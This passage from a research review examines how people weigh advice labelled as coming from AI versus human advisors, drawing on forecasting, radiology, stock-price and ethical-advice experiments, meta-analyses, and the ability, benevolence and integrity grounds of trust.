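Logg and colleagues conclude that ignoring the algorithm made the professionals less accurate than the online participants. The evidence that ignoring it hurt their accuracy is weak. The researchers used the Brier score, which adds the squared errors on the two possible outcomes and runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. The advice scored 0.08 on one question, 0.42 on another and 1.55 on the third, which was about an event that was forecast at 12% and happened days before the deadline. Someone who adopted all of the advice would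 have averaged 0.68, which is worse than the 0.50 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Good forecasts can be unlucky, but three questions are too few to show how much accuracy professionals lose by ignoring such advice.

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave diagnostic advice to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. The second group often reads chest X-rays but has less training in doing so. Each physician saw eight cases with an X-ray, a short history and a proposed diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the advice, which was correct in six of the cases and incorrect in two. The study attributed the advice to an AI called CHEST-AI in half of the design and to an experienced radiologist, Dr. S. Johnson, in the other half. It described both sources' records as "on par with experts in the field", so the label gave physicians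 no reason to think one was more accurate.

The radiologists rated the advice about half a point higher on a seven-point scale when it was labelled as Dr. Johnson's. Each rating combined a physician's answers to four questions, including how much they trusted the source and whether they would consult it again. Among the other physicians, the gap was smaller and could be due to chance. The label had no clear effect on the final diagnoses in either group.

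Gaube and colleagues counted physicians as correct whenever they rejected a wrong diagnosis, even if they replaced it with another wrong one. Their "diagnostic accuracy" therefore measures whether physicians agreed with the advice when it was right and disagreed when it was wrong. If physicians had followed Dr. Johnson more readily, those who saw that label would have done better on the six correct cases and worse on the two incorrect ones. The results don't clearly show this pattern, though the margin of error for physicians outside radiology is wide enough to allow for a moderate preference for Dr. Johnson's advice.

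Many physicians accepted wrong advice, whatever its label. Among radiologists, 28% accepted both wrong diagnoses and 28% rejected both, so as a group they accepted about half of the wrong diagnoses they saw. The other physicians accepted about 62%. Some physicians would have made the same mistakes without the advice, because some cases involved known blind spots in reading X-rays. Nobody gave a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so these mistakes can't be separated from reliance on it.

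As with the moral advice that Landes and colleagues studied, people rated the sources differently but followed them about equally. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or that the ratings didn't reflect what the radiologists really thought. The radiologists may instead have judged the diagnosis mainly by the X-ray.

### Slower answers to AI advice

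A doctor might follow an AI's advice as often as a colleague's but hesitate longer first, and agreement rates would not show the difference. van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, therefore measured response times. In each of two experiments, 46 people recruited online looked at X-rays of limbs with a one-line verdict above each image, such as "AI: Fractured". They had to respond quickly, pressing one key to agree and another to disagree. Everyone judged the same 196 images twice, once with verdicts from an AI and once with verdicts from humans. The humans were other participants in the first experiment and trained radiologists in the second. The verdicts were right in roughly 60 to 65% of cases.

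People took 90 milliseconds longer to respond to the AI than to other participants, and 47 milliseconds longer than to radiologists. Agreement rates hardly differed. The only clear difference was in the second experiment, where people agreed with 92% of the radiologists' correct verdicts of no fracture and 88% of the AI's.

To explain the delay, van Maanen and colleagues fitted a standard model of quick decisions. It treats each decision as a race between two running totals of evidence, one for agreeing and one for disagreeing, and the person gives whichever answer reaches its threshold first. People could be slower with AI advice because evidence builds up more slowly, as it might if they thought the AI less informative, or because they set a higher threshold, as people do when told to avoid mistakes. In the first experiment, evidence built up at the same speed for AI and human advice, but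 the thresholds for both agreeing and disagreeing were higher with AI advice, so people wanted more evidence before accepting or rejecting the AI's verdict.

A person with higher thresholds looks at advice more carefully and may then agree with it just as often. This differs from distrust as most people understand it, because someone who thinks an advisor is usually wrong should be quick to reject its advice. Looking more carefully could be an advantage for a clinician if she has the time.

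The second experiment supports the explanation only weakly. The model has four thresholds, one each for agreeing and disagreeing with correct and incorrect advice. In the first experiment, the probability that the threshold was higher for AI advice was between 82% and 99% for all four. In the second, it was between 70% and 83% for three and 31% for the fourth. The first experiment's instructions are also a problem, because participants read that the study would compare an image-classification algorithm with human judgement to validate the algorithm. People who believe they are helping to test an AI have a reason to check its answers more carefully than they might in a clinic.

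### Paying for advice before seeing it

The advice in the studies above was free, but Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, asked how much people would pay for advice. In their first experiment, 311 students at the University of Osaka saw ten charts, each showing a year of prices for an unnamed American stock, and forecast each stock's price 30 days ahead. A perfect forecast earned 20 points, and students lost one point for each percentage point of error. They then learned that they would forecast the same ten prices again and could buy advice. Some were offered advice from a machine-learning algorithm, others the average forecast of 198 certified financial analysts, and the rest the average forecast of 233 students at their own university.

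People who name a price often bluff, so Hanaki and colleagues used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method to prevent this.

1. The student states the most she would pay for a forecast, from 0 to 10 points.
2. For each chart, the computer draws a price at random between 0.1 and 10 points.
3. If the price is no higher than her limit, she gets the advice and pays the computer's price. Otherwise she gets no advice and pays nothing.

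Her limit decides whether she buys the advice but not what she pays, so she does best by stating what it is worth to her. If it is worth 5 points to her and she states 8, she may have to pay 7. If she states 2, she will miss the chance to buy it for 3.

| Source | Average limit, in points | Share of the way moved after buying | Average change in forecast score after buying | Change after paying for the advice |
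|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 4.97 | about 0.8 | +0.07 | −3.08 |
| Analysts | 4.21 | about 0.8 | +0.94 | −2.17 |
| Students | 3.02 | 0.57 | +1.21 | −1.43 |

At 6 yen to the point, the average limits were about 30 yen per forecast for the algorithm, 25 for the analysts and 18 for the students. The limits for the algorithm and the analysts were clearly higher than those for the students, but the difference between the algorithm and the analysts could be chance (p = 0.095). The algorithm's forecasts were the least accurate of the three, and students who bought them improved less than students who made their second forecast without advice. Buyers lost points on average with every source. Only 6% offered nothing for the algorithm's forecasts, 8% for the analysts' and 20% for their fellow students', although anyone who thinks that stock prices already reflect everything publicly known should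 have offered nothing for any of them.

The offers isolate the effect of the label, because students made them before seeing any advice or learning how accurate their own forecasts were. How far students moved their forecasts after buying advice may also reflect differences in the advice, because each source gave its own forecasts, which may have differed in how close they were to the students' own. Only students who had offered enough received advice, and paying for it may have made them more inclined to use it. That probably explains why they moved so much further than people usually do with free advice.

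In February 2026, Hanaki and colleagues repeated the experiment with 201 participants, using only the algorithm and the analysts. Participants now earned the points they could spend, made a new offer for each of 20 charts, and saw after every chart how good the advice had been, even if they had not bought it. This time participants offered similar amounts for the two sources, but those who bought advice relied more on the analysts, moving between 71% and 77% of the way towards the analysts' forecasts and about 60% of the way towards the algorithm's. They may have been responding to results rather than to the label, since they could see that the analysts' advice helped more.

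The amount people offer for an advisor's forecast is one measure of their willingness to depend on it, but it didn't reliably predict how far they moved towards the advice. Hanaki and colleagues found no link for any source in their first experiment. In the second, people who offered one point more for the algorithm's advice moved about 3 percentage points further towards it, while there was no detectable link for the analysts. The difference between these two links is within the margin of error in the simplest version of the analysis, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that willingness to depend matters more for machines.

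### How the measure can reverse the order

The forecasting experiment by Liu and Sinchaisri shows how easily a ranking of advisors can change. They estimated in two ways how much weight their 69 participants gave each source when it was the only one on the screen.

| Source | Pooled weight (95% interval) | Average of each person's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Company AI | 0.65 (0.42 to 0.79) | 0.38 |
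| Personal AI | 0.55 (0.36 to 0.70) | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 (0.37 to 0.71) | 0.44 |

People relied most on the company's AI according to the pooled weights but least according to the personal averages, even though both measures come from the same forecasts. The pooled method fits one weight to all the forecasts together, and each forecast counts in proportion to the square of the distance between the first answer and the advice. Suppose one person moves 80% of the way towards advice 100 units away, and another moves 20% of the way towards advice 20 units away. Their weights average 0.5, but the pooled weight is 0.78 because the first person's forecast counts 25 times as much.

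Neither column shows a dependable difference between the sources. The intervals overlap almost completely, and the differences between the personal averages could also be due to chance. The design also couldn't isolate the effect of the label, because each source appeared in two rounds, always with its own forecasting tasks and in the same order. People may have relied more on one source because its tasks were harder or because they had by then seen how earlier advice turned out. Liu and Sinchaisri also say that the comparison does not identify an effect of the source.

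### What could explain the conflict

Önkal and colleagues' first study differs from Logg and colleagues' first experiment in the task, the year, the person to whom the human advice was attributed and the name of the machine. Any of these could have reversed the result, and comparing the two experiments can't show which did. Better evidence comes from changes that researchers made within a single study.

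The best-supported explanation for the differing results is that the studies used different kinds of human adviser. Önkal and colleagues compared a model with an expert, while Logg and colleagues mostly compared an algorithm with people who knew no more than the participant. Hanaki and colleagues' first experiment included both kinds of human, and participants strongly preferred the algorithm to students but preferred it at most slightly to analysts. It is therefore misleading to say that people prefer algorithms to "humans" when the humans are strangers from an earlier experiment. A clinician who consults a senior colleague is more like Önkal and colleagues' participants.

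But the human's expertise can't explain every result. The online participants who were compared with national security professionals preferred an algorithm even to the average forecast from a tournament. Van Maanen and colleagues expected radiologists to show a stronger aversion to AI advice than other participants, but the radiologists' delay for AI advice was shorter.

The subject of the advice does not fully explain how much the label matters. In Logg and colleagues' experiments, the gap between the labels stayed between 0.12 and 0.16 for subjects ranging from body weights to romance. With stock prices, however, participants preferred experts in a 2009 experiment, relied equally on both labels in Hanaki and colleagues' first experiment, and relied more on analysts in their second. Something other than the subject must have differed between these experiments. Whether people can check the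 advice may matter more than its subject, since physicians looking at an X-ray depend much less on a label than students guessing next month's stock price.

Growing familiarity with algorithms since 2009 doesn't by itself explain the order of the results well. Logg and colleagues cite work from 1998 by Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga, in which people agreed with an argument more often when it came from an "expert system", an early kind of decision support program, than when it came from a human. In Osaka, reliance shifted towards the human analysts between the 2023–24 and 2026 experiments. Familiarity may still have an effect, but the later Osaka experiment can't show one because it also added feedback and changed how participants got their points.

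The experiments also differed in how they rewarded participants. Hanaki and colleagues paid for every point of accuracy, Logg and colleagues mostly gave accurate participants a better chance in a raffle, and Gaube and colleagues entered physicians in a raffle regardless of their answers. Paying for accuracy might make people ignore the label and think harder about the advice, or it might make them rely more on the source that sounds safest. None of these experiments offered some participants more for accuracy than others, so they provide no evidence either way.

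Researchers could separate these explanations by crossing them in one experiment, but they would need many participants. In Logg and colleagues' first experiment, individual weights had a standard deviation of about 0.36. With that much variation and one answer per person, it takes about 170 people for each label to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.11, the size that Önkal and colleagues found. Detecting that the gap is 0.11 larger for an expert than for a fellow student, or with payment than without it, takes about 340 people in each of four groups, or about 1,350 in all. Asking each person several questions would reduce these numbers. Pooling results from many studies would also reduce them, but those studies would differ from one another in the same ways as these do.

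## When people prefer a machine's advice, a person's, or both together

By pooling hundreds of experiments, researchers can look for what the settings in which people favour the machine have in common.

In this research, "algorithm aversion" means that people on average favoured the human for a given task, human alternative and measure, and "algorithm appreciation" means that they favoured the machine. Neither term describes a personal trait, since the same person might follow a navigation app to a friend's house and then ask the friend for advice about a quarrel. People do differ in their general leanings. Shu, Jia and He (2026), in *Who Listens to AI?*, suggest that people with high attachment anxiety, who fear rejection by those close to them, may appreciate AI advice more than is rational. But a stable trait can't explain why the same group's preference changes from topic to topic.

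### How a meta-analysis combines the studies

The studies don't share a scale. Some record the weight of advice, others a rating or the share of people who choose the machine. A meta-analysis, which is a statistical summary of many studies, therefore converts every result to a common unit. The usual one is Cohen's d:

d = (average for the machine − average for the human) / standard deviation

where the standard deviation measures how much people in the same group differ from one another. For example, Osborne and Bailey (2025), in *Me vs. the machine?*, asked people to rate how effective a piece of dating advice was. The average rating was 5.30 when the label named ChatGPT as the author and 5.85 when it named another online worker. The standard deviations of 1.34 and 1.09 combine to about 1.22, so d is −0.55/1.22, or −0.45. The minus sign means that people favoured the human.

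If ratings follow a bell curve and we draw one rater at random from each group, a d of −0.45 means that the rater who saw the human label gives the higher rating about 62% of the time. The two groups' ratings overlap a lot, so this effect doesn't mean that most people reject AI advice.

The meta-analyst then averages the effects, giving more weight to more precise studies. A study with 200 people in each group should count four times as much as one with 50, if both estimate the same true effect. But a study of dating advice and a study of stock prices probably have different true effects, and the spread of those effects is then as informative as their average. If true effects vary from setting to setting with a standard deviation of 0.3, the larger study should count only about 1.3 times as much, because even a perfect measurement in one setting would leave much uncertainty about the others.

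### Capability and personal treatment

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) pooled 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. The studies cover 93 situations, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025). Many of them, such as those on robot waiters, news articles written by software and automated job interviews, are not judge-advisor experiments. The pool includes Logg and colleagues' paper but not Önkal and colleagues'.

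Coders rated how capable AI seemed compared with humans in each situation, and how much the task called for personalised treatment. Participants favoured AI where it seemed more capable and personalised treatment seemed unnecessary (d = 0.27, 95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). They favoured humans in the remaining situations (d = −0.50, 95% confidence interval −0.63 to −0.37). If one person rating the AI and another rating the human were drawn at random, the AI would get the higher rating 58% of the time in the first group of situations and 36% of the time in the others.

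The table splits the situations into four groups and leaves out eight outliers. The last column gives the range in which the true effect should fall for about eight in ten new settings of that kind.

| Does AI seem more capable? | Does the task call for personal treatment? | Effects | Average d | Range for new settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 106 | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| Yes | Yes | 27 | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
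| No | Yes | 181 | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| No | No | 92 | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

After outliers are removed, aversion is weaker than −0.50 in all three groups. The ranges are wide. Even where both conditions favour AI, about one new setting in five should show aversion, so the two conditions predict the average of many studies much better than the result of a single new one. The claim that capability alone isn't enough depends on the second row, which has the narrowest range but only 27 effects. Selective publication may have distorted some of these averages, though not in a consistent direction. Qin and colleagues found that published studies showed much stronger aversion than unpublished ones in the third group and much weaker aversion in the second.

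Four examples show how the account works. Hiring takes up two rows because the answer depends on who is asked.

| Situation | Does AI seem more capable? | Does it call for personal treatment? | Predicted preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock price forecast | Yes | No | Machine |
| Skin diagnosis, for the patient | Perhaps | Yes | Human |
| Hiring, for the recruiter | Yes | No | Machine |
| Hiring, for the applicant | Perhaps | Yes | Human |
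| Relationship advice | No | Yes | Human |

A stock's price next month doesn't depend on who wants to know it, so on this account only the adviser's capability should matter. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) lists stock forecasts among the tasks for which people readily turn to AI. But Önkal and colleagues' participants favoured the expert, and the students in Osaka had no clear preference between an algorithm and financial analysts. The account could still hold if these participants didn't think the machine was more capable. That may be true, but it needs evidence other than the preference itself, because otherwise the account could explain any result.

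Skin diagnosis is the standard example of a task that AI can do well but patients still don't want it to do, because they feel that a doctor should understand their particular circumstances. A dermatologist who consults the same system wants a second reading of an image of someone else's skin, so that concern doesn't apply to her. Patients' aversion to AI diagnosis is therefore weak evidence about how clinicians treat a decision support system.

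MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* points out that a recruiter may see ranking résumés as an impersonal chore that software does better, while an applicant may resent the software because the application is personal to her. Most people probably think that relationship advice is personal and that AI is no better at it than a person.

Personal treatment could matter for either of two reasons. A patient may believe that an algorithm works from the average case and will miss what is unusual about hers, so she expects larger errors in her own case than the published accuracy suggests. Her preference is then still about accuracy. Or she may want someone to see her as an individual, whether or not this improves the diagnosis. Jackson Lu, one of Qin's co-authors, mentions both reasons in MIT's account, saying that people want to see themselves as unique and feel that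 AI can't grasp their personal situations. The coders' ratings don't distinguish between the two reasons. Proof that the system is accurate for patients like her should win over a patient who worries about errors, but it doesn't provide the recognition that the other patient wants.

The capability condition is less surprising, since believing that AI is better at a task is already a good reason to prefer its advice. Qin and colleagues also tried simpler descriptions of the tasks. Thirteen coders rated how far each situation called for logical analysis and how far it involved emotions, but no combination with these ratings identified settings with clear appreciation. Where AI seemed more capable, the average d was 0.18 for emotional tasks and 0.07 for unemotional ones, and neither differed reliably from zero. "Personal" therefore seems to mean something different from "emotional" here, and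 a tax return, for example, can be highly personal without stirring anyone's feelings.

### Changes over time, and acting on advice

The papers that Qin and colleagues pooled had all appeared by 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 effects from 76,142 people over two decades and found an average d of −0.21, a mild preference for humans. The effect shrank from −0.42 in the studies from 2015 to 2019 to −0.12 in those from 2020 on. In the later studies, people thought the machine about as competent as the human (0.02), but their feelings (−0.17) and behavioural responses (−0.19) still favoured the human.

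The averages can't show whether people have changed their minds about AI or researchers have moved to tasks on which AI does better. In *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, a meta-analysis of customer service, Miederer (2026) still describes customers as reacting more negatively to automated agents than to human ones.

Zehnle and colleagues' data also support the idea that the kind of human matters, which is the explanation that best fits the single label experiments. The average d was −0.27 when the alternative was a human expert and 0.01 when it was someone without expertise. Other findings differ more between meta-analyses. Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation for robots than for algorithms without a body, whereas Zehnle and colleagues found that robots provoked the most negative responses. Only 13 of Zehnle and colleagues' 440 effects concerned robots,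 so their result is less certain than Qin and colleagues'.

Another meta-analysis, described in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, found that people generally preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but bystanders who only evaluated the advice showed no significant preference. The preference for human advice was weaker when the decision felt remote to the people making it, for instance because it had little to do with them personally. This fits Qin and colleagues' finding that appreciation is stronger when researchers measure attitudes than when they measure behaviour.

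People may be more cautious when they would bear the consequences of a mistake, but the difference could also come from what each group sees. Bystanders in these studies evaluate content that an AI or a human has produced, while people who must decide may know little more than who is offering the recommendation. If the AI's text is good, bystanders may favour it for its quality. To isolate the effect of having to act, researchers would need to show both groups the same text and give only one of them a decision to make.

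### Whether seeing the advice removes the preference

Osborne and Bailey asked 283 people whose advice they would rather have on ten topics, on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human). The participants saw no advice.

| Topic | Average preference |
|---|---|
| Technology and software | 46 |
| Cooking and recipes | 54 |
| Travel | 57 |
| Entertainment | 59 |
| Finance | 63 |
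| Health and wellness | 65 |
| Legal questions | 66 |
| Career and education | 66 |
| Personal development | 71 |
| Dating and relationships | 81 |

Technology was the only topic whose average fell on the AI's side of 50. The order of the topics fits the capability and personalization account fairly well, including the place of finance, since advice about one's savings is more personal than a share price forecast. People also disagreed about each topic, with standard deviations of 23 to 29 points, so many must have preferred a human even for help with software.

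Osborne and Bailey then tested relationship advice, the topic on which people least wanted AI. They collected advice about a dating problem from 95 online workers and from ChatGPT, then showed another 168 people the ChatGPT advice and one of the human answers without saying who wrote them. These readers rated ChatGPT's advice higher for quality (d = 0.54), effectiveness (d = 0.37) and even authenticity (d = 0.22). So a visible difference in quality doesn't explain the strong preference for human relationship advice, at least when the humans are ordinary online workers.

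The label affected people's ratings even when they could read the advice. When Osborne and Bailey showed new participants the ChatGPT advice and randomly named either ChatGPT or another online worker as its author, the ChatGPT label lowered ratings of quality by about 0.3 points and of authenticity by about 0.8. It also made participants less inclined to recommend following the advice (d = −0.33). Earlier participants, who saw no labels, had rated ChatGPT's advice higher than the human answers by about 1 point for quality and 0.4 for authenticity. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but it suggests that people would still rate correctly labeled AI advice higher than human advice on quality, but lower on authenticity.

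People who first tried to write their own advice on the problem rated the quality of ChatGPT's advice somewhat higher (5.74) than people who read ChatGPT's advice first (5.46). Perhaps they had learned from trying that good advice is hard to write.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, tested more directly whether seeing the advice changes people's preference. They took 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, gave GPT-4 one example of Appiah's style, and had it answer the same letters. In the main experiment, 642 people each considered five dilemmas under one of three conditions.

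| What participants saw | Share of choices for the AI |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 27.4% |
| Both answers, with their authors named | 46.8% |
| Both answers, without the authors' names | 53.7% |

Reading the advice appeared to remove most of the aversion, but the two groups answered different questions. People who saw only the dilemma said whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT, while those who saw the answers said which was more useful to the letter writer. Someone can find the AI's answer more useful and still want to hear from a person. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that the change of question may explain some of the 19-point rise.

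The comparison between named and unnamed authors doesn't have this problem, because both groups answered the same question about the same texts. The AI did about 7 points worse when the authors were named. The label had a real but small effect, given that the human was a philosophy professor with a national column.

The participants also seem to have judged the answers by their content. On four dilemmas, the AI did worse after people had seen its advice. These were less emotional questions, such as whether one may move unattended beach gear, and Appiah had given clear instructions while GPT-4 stayed abstract. Seeing an advisor's work can therefore weaken or strengthen a preference for humans, depending on the work.

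### A human advisor who uses AI

Patients usually receive an AI's advice through a doctor, who may have accepted it, rejected it or never looked at it. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked members of the German public to imagine being the patient in four eye examinations. The doctor always made the final decision. In some versions, an AI only highlighted features in the retinal images ("descriptive support"), and in others it also suggested a diagnosis. The second experiment, with 570 people, also varied whether the doctor looked at the AI's output immediately or formed an opinion first. The table gives the average ratings on seven-point scales.

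| The doctor's use of AI | Trust in the medical decisions | Willingness to follow the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.17 | 5.54 |
| Descriptive, straight away | 5.51 | 5.89 |
| Descriptive, after own opinion | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| Diagnostic, straight away | 4.87 | 5.38 |
| Diagnostic, after own opinion | 5.35 | 5.67 |

AI support raised trust in the decisions when it left the diagnosis to the doctor, and lowered trust only when the AI suggested a diagnosis before the doctor had reached one. Participants also rated the doctor in that version as less trustworthy and more likely to overlook their individual circumstances, although they were never told in the vignettes that the AI was wrong or that the doctor had deferred to it. Their main concern about the AI was that it could impair the doctor's judgement, and many worried in their comments that doctors would rely too much on its suggestions.

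Patients prefer that a doctor make a judgment before seeing the AI's advice, as participants do in a judge-advisor experiment. This order may not protect patients as well as they hope, because answering first made participants in a study by Spillner and colleagues more likely to accept a wrong prediction. Those participants were recruited online and were not doctors, but the result is a reason not to assume that the workflow patients trust most is the safest.

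Willingness to follow the advice varied less than trust did, and it didn't differ reliably between the versions in Schaffernak and colleagues' first experiment. Each imagined examination ended with a worrying result that called for action, so people may have chosen to follow the advice as a precaution. The participants averaged about 25 years old, much younger than most people with glaucoma.

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, looked at what happens when an AI visibly corrects a human advisor. Their 157 participants played students planning a semester with an academic advisor. In half of the versions, the advisor failed to notice that a chosen course was invalid. Then either the advisor found the problem in a rule book, an AI the advisor had consulted found it, or an AI monitoring the conversation flagged it automatically.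 Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

The advisor's error lowered trust in the advisor from 85 out of 100 to 64 without AI, and from 83 to 67 when the advisor used the AI. People who had watched the AI catch a mistake rated it no higher than people who had seen no mistake. Kim and colleagues conclude that people hold the human advisor responsible even when the AI does part of the work. However, they didn't ask about responsibility, and participants may have given the AI no credit because they simply expected a program that checks courses against fixed rules to catch mistakes.

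The AI may have reduced the drop in students' willingness to use the same advisor again a little. Their willingness fell by 2.0 points on a seven-point scale without AI, by 1.2 when the advisor requested the AI's help and by 0.6 when the AI worked automatically. With fewer than 30 people in each group, these differences could be due to chance.

In these two studies, people mainly judged the human, but experiments with numerical estimates had different results. Darrah, Cheung and colleagues, in *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, gave people identical advice and attributed it to a human, an algorithm or both. In two experiments, people discounted the human's advice more than the algorithm's. People discounted the combined advice less than the human's, but no less than the algorithm's. The researchers had expected people to discount the algorithm's advice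 after feedback showed that it was good but not perfect, and had hoped that adding a human would remedy this.

The two conditions in Qin and colleagues' account could explain this contrast. An estimate needs no personal treatment, so a human has little to add if the algorithm seems more capable. A patient wants the doctor's attention to her own case, and an AI that suggests the diagnosis seems to replace that attention. This explanation is a guess, because no experiment has yet given the same people both kinds of task with the same combinations of human and machine.

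People can also combine the two sources by asking a professional and then checking the answer with an AI. PsyPost's *Using AI to verify human advice could damage your professional relationships* describes four studies in which human advisors were less motivated to work with clients who had also consulted an AI. The reaction was stronger than when clients had consulted another human. The researchers suggest that advisors feel insulted by the comparison. Clients who check advice this way may therefore get less effort from the advisor, even if the AI gives them better information.

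### Preferences and weights

Most of this evidence measures what people prefer or how they rate a source, not how far they move towards its advice. Zehnle and colleagues classed only 67 of their 440 effects as measures of behaviour. The two kinds of measure can give very different results. Suppose everyone thinks a human advisor is very slightly better than a machine, and would give the human's advice a weight of 0.40 and the machine's 0.38. If a researcher makes them choose one, all of them will choose the human, and the result will look like overwhelming aversion to the machine. Users may also have no choice of advisor, as when a warning appears on the screen. A user who would have chosen a human still has to decide what to do with the warning, and her preference is weak evidence of what she will decide.

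Himmelstein and Budescu reported in a 2023 paper on forecasting that a preference for human or algorithmic advice doesn't predict whether or how people use it. Logg and Schlund argued in 2024 that the findings of algorithm aversion and appreciation are compatible once researchers separate hypothetical judgements from real ones. In Landes and colleagues' dilemmas, for example, the label changed people's trust ratings but not how much they changed their answers.

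A reader also cannot convert a d into a weight. A d of −0.50 would correspond to a gap of 0.18 in weight if it came from weights that varied as much as those in Logg and colleagues' first experiment, but it would not correspond to any weight if it came from ratings of a robot waiter.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* found that, of the features it covered, only information suggesting how good the advisor was independently predicted the overall weight people gave to advice. Even when the description suggested a low-quality advisor, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice. This suggests that the label "AI" raises or lowers the weight of advice mainly through what it implies about the advisor's quality.

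## The grounds of trust, and what an advisor's mistake does to them

People judge an advisor on motives as well as accuracy. A patient may think a surgeon is highly skilled but still wonder whether he recommends so many operations because he earns a fee for each one. Mayer and colleagues cover both skill and motives in their three grounds for judging someone trustworthy: ability, benevolence and integrity.

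### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Ability means having the skills for the task. Benevolence means wishing the other person well, and integrity means holding to principles that the other person accepts. *Mortal Versus Machine* (Prahl, 2018) explains why an advisor needs all three. People may not trust a very able advisor who wants to hurt them. In a moral decision, an able and well-meaning advisor may still not see what the decision-maker thinks is at stake.

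Ability is the easiest ground of trust to apply to machines, since anyone with enough past cases can count how often a system was right. It is harder to know how far the ability extends. A radiologist who reads chest X-rays well will also notice if someone has sent her the wrong patient's file, and her colleagues take this for granted. A system may read the X-rays equally well but never notice the mix-up.

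A machine presumably has no goodwill towards anyone, but its designers had a purpose that may not suit the user, and this can affect accuracy. Suppose that a buyer guesses the value of flats with a typical error of £10,000, and that a valuation program's typical error is £5,000. The most accurate average of the two gives the program's estimates a weight of 0.8. Now suppose that the estate agent who supplies the program has set it to add £10,000 to every estimate. Measured in thousands of pounds, this bias raises the program's average squared error from 25 to 125. The buyer's own is 100, so the best weight for the program falls to 100/(100 + 125), or 0.44. If the buyer finds out about the bias, she can subtract £10,000 from each estimate and go back to a weight of 0.8. Even a decision-maker who cares only about accuracy therefore has a reason to ask about an advisor's motives.

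The closest equivalent to integrity in a machine is whether the process behind its recommendations applies acceptable rules to everyone alike. People sometimes prefer machines in this respect. In three online experiments, 823 people made decisions with advice from an experienced colleague, an AI or a conventional program with a fixed algorithm. In the first experiment, which concerned loan applications, participants also rated how willing they would be to have such an advisor alone judge them. On a seven-point scale, the average was 2.8 for the colleague, 3.7 for the AI and 3.9 for the conventional program, yet the same people trusted the colleague most as an advisor. The researchers suggest that people expect a machine to judge them with less personal bias.

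Everett and colleagues divide trust more simply, into performance trust, which concerns whether a system works reliably, and moral trust, which concerns whether it is ethical and sincere. Moral trust requires only that people judge the system as if it had morals, whether or not it does. People can have one kind of trust in a system without the other. Autonomous weapons could be more efficient than soldiers, but people strongly disapprove of their use in military strikes, largely because they see the weapons as less moral. A chatbot that invents a drug interaction could lose either kind of trust. A clinician who thinks it made an error will want to know how often this happens, while one who thinks it lied has reason to doubt everything else it has told her.

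### What a human advisor offers besides the advice

A human advisor can share responsibility, which Harvey and Fischer thought was one reason people take advice. If a clinician drops an antibiotic on a senior colleague's advice and the child gets worse, both of them may have to explain the decision. A program can't share responsibility in this way, although its developer might have to. In the three experiments with 823 people, participants rated how far their advisor took responsibility for its actions. The colleague's average ratings were between 4.4 and 5.1 out of 7, and those for the two kinds of machine were between 2.7 and 3.7.

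Prahl raises the possibility that people who use highly automated systems feel less responsible because "the system did it". If so, users can feel less responsible without anyone else feeling more so. It may also be easier to blame a machine than a colleague, who could be hurt.

A colleague has a reputation to lose as well. If he gives bad advice, people will stop asking him, so he has a reason to check his facts or admit that he doesn't know. The company behind a program also has a reputation, but one clinician's bad experience hardly affects it. The program will keep making the same recommendations until someone changes it.

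Decision-makers can also question a colleague. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, point out that human advisors generally can't state their average error but can answer further questions. A coloured signal in a medical record can't, whereas a chatbot can, so this advantage of human advisors has shrunk. A chatbot's answer is new text, however, and needn't describe how it arrived at the recommendation. (People's accounts of their own reasons aren't always accurate either.)

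Human contact may make people more willing to accept a program's decisions. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Walther studied an investment service in which a program managed the portfolios and clients were randomly matched with human advisors whose quality of support varied. In Walther's model, clients may dislike dealing with an algorithm, think it performs badly or be unsure how well it performs, and human interaction can ease all three. Dislike of dealing with an algorithm was the main source of aversion. If that holds elsewhere, proof of accuracy would remove only part of people's reluctance to use a program.

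### Whose interests and whose values

Often one organisation buys a decision support system, someone else uses it, and the decisions affect a third person. An alert to stop an antibiotic may be meant to protect the patient from side effects, slow the spread of resistant bacteria or save the clinic money. The clinician can't tell from the alert which the designers intended. A colleague can have mixed motives too, but she may know him well enough to guess them, and she can get a second opinion from someone with different motives. She could check a system's purpose by looking at the direction of its mistakes. If nearly all of them save the clinic money, she has reason to distrust its purpose even if mistakes are rare.

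Some decisions depend more on values than on interests. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* tested what people want from an AI advisor when its decision and its reasons can each match or conflict with their values. The 121 participants, from the United States and Britain, completed a questionnaire about their values and read eight everyday dilemmas. In one, the choice is between attending a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a work presentation. Three AI advisors replied to each dilemma, and participants chose which one they would ask about a similar decision. The table gives the replies for a participant who ranks care for those close to her above achievement.

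| What matches her values | Recommendation | Reason given | Share of all choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows care for the friend | 31% |
| Decision only | Go to the party | It shows competence and strengthens her reputation | 29% |
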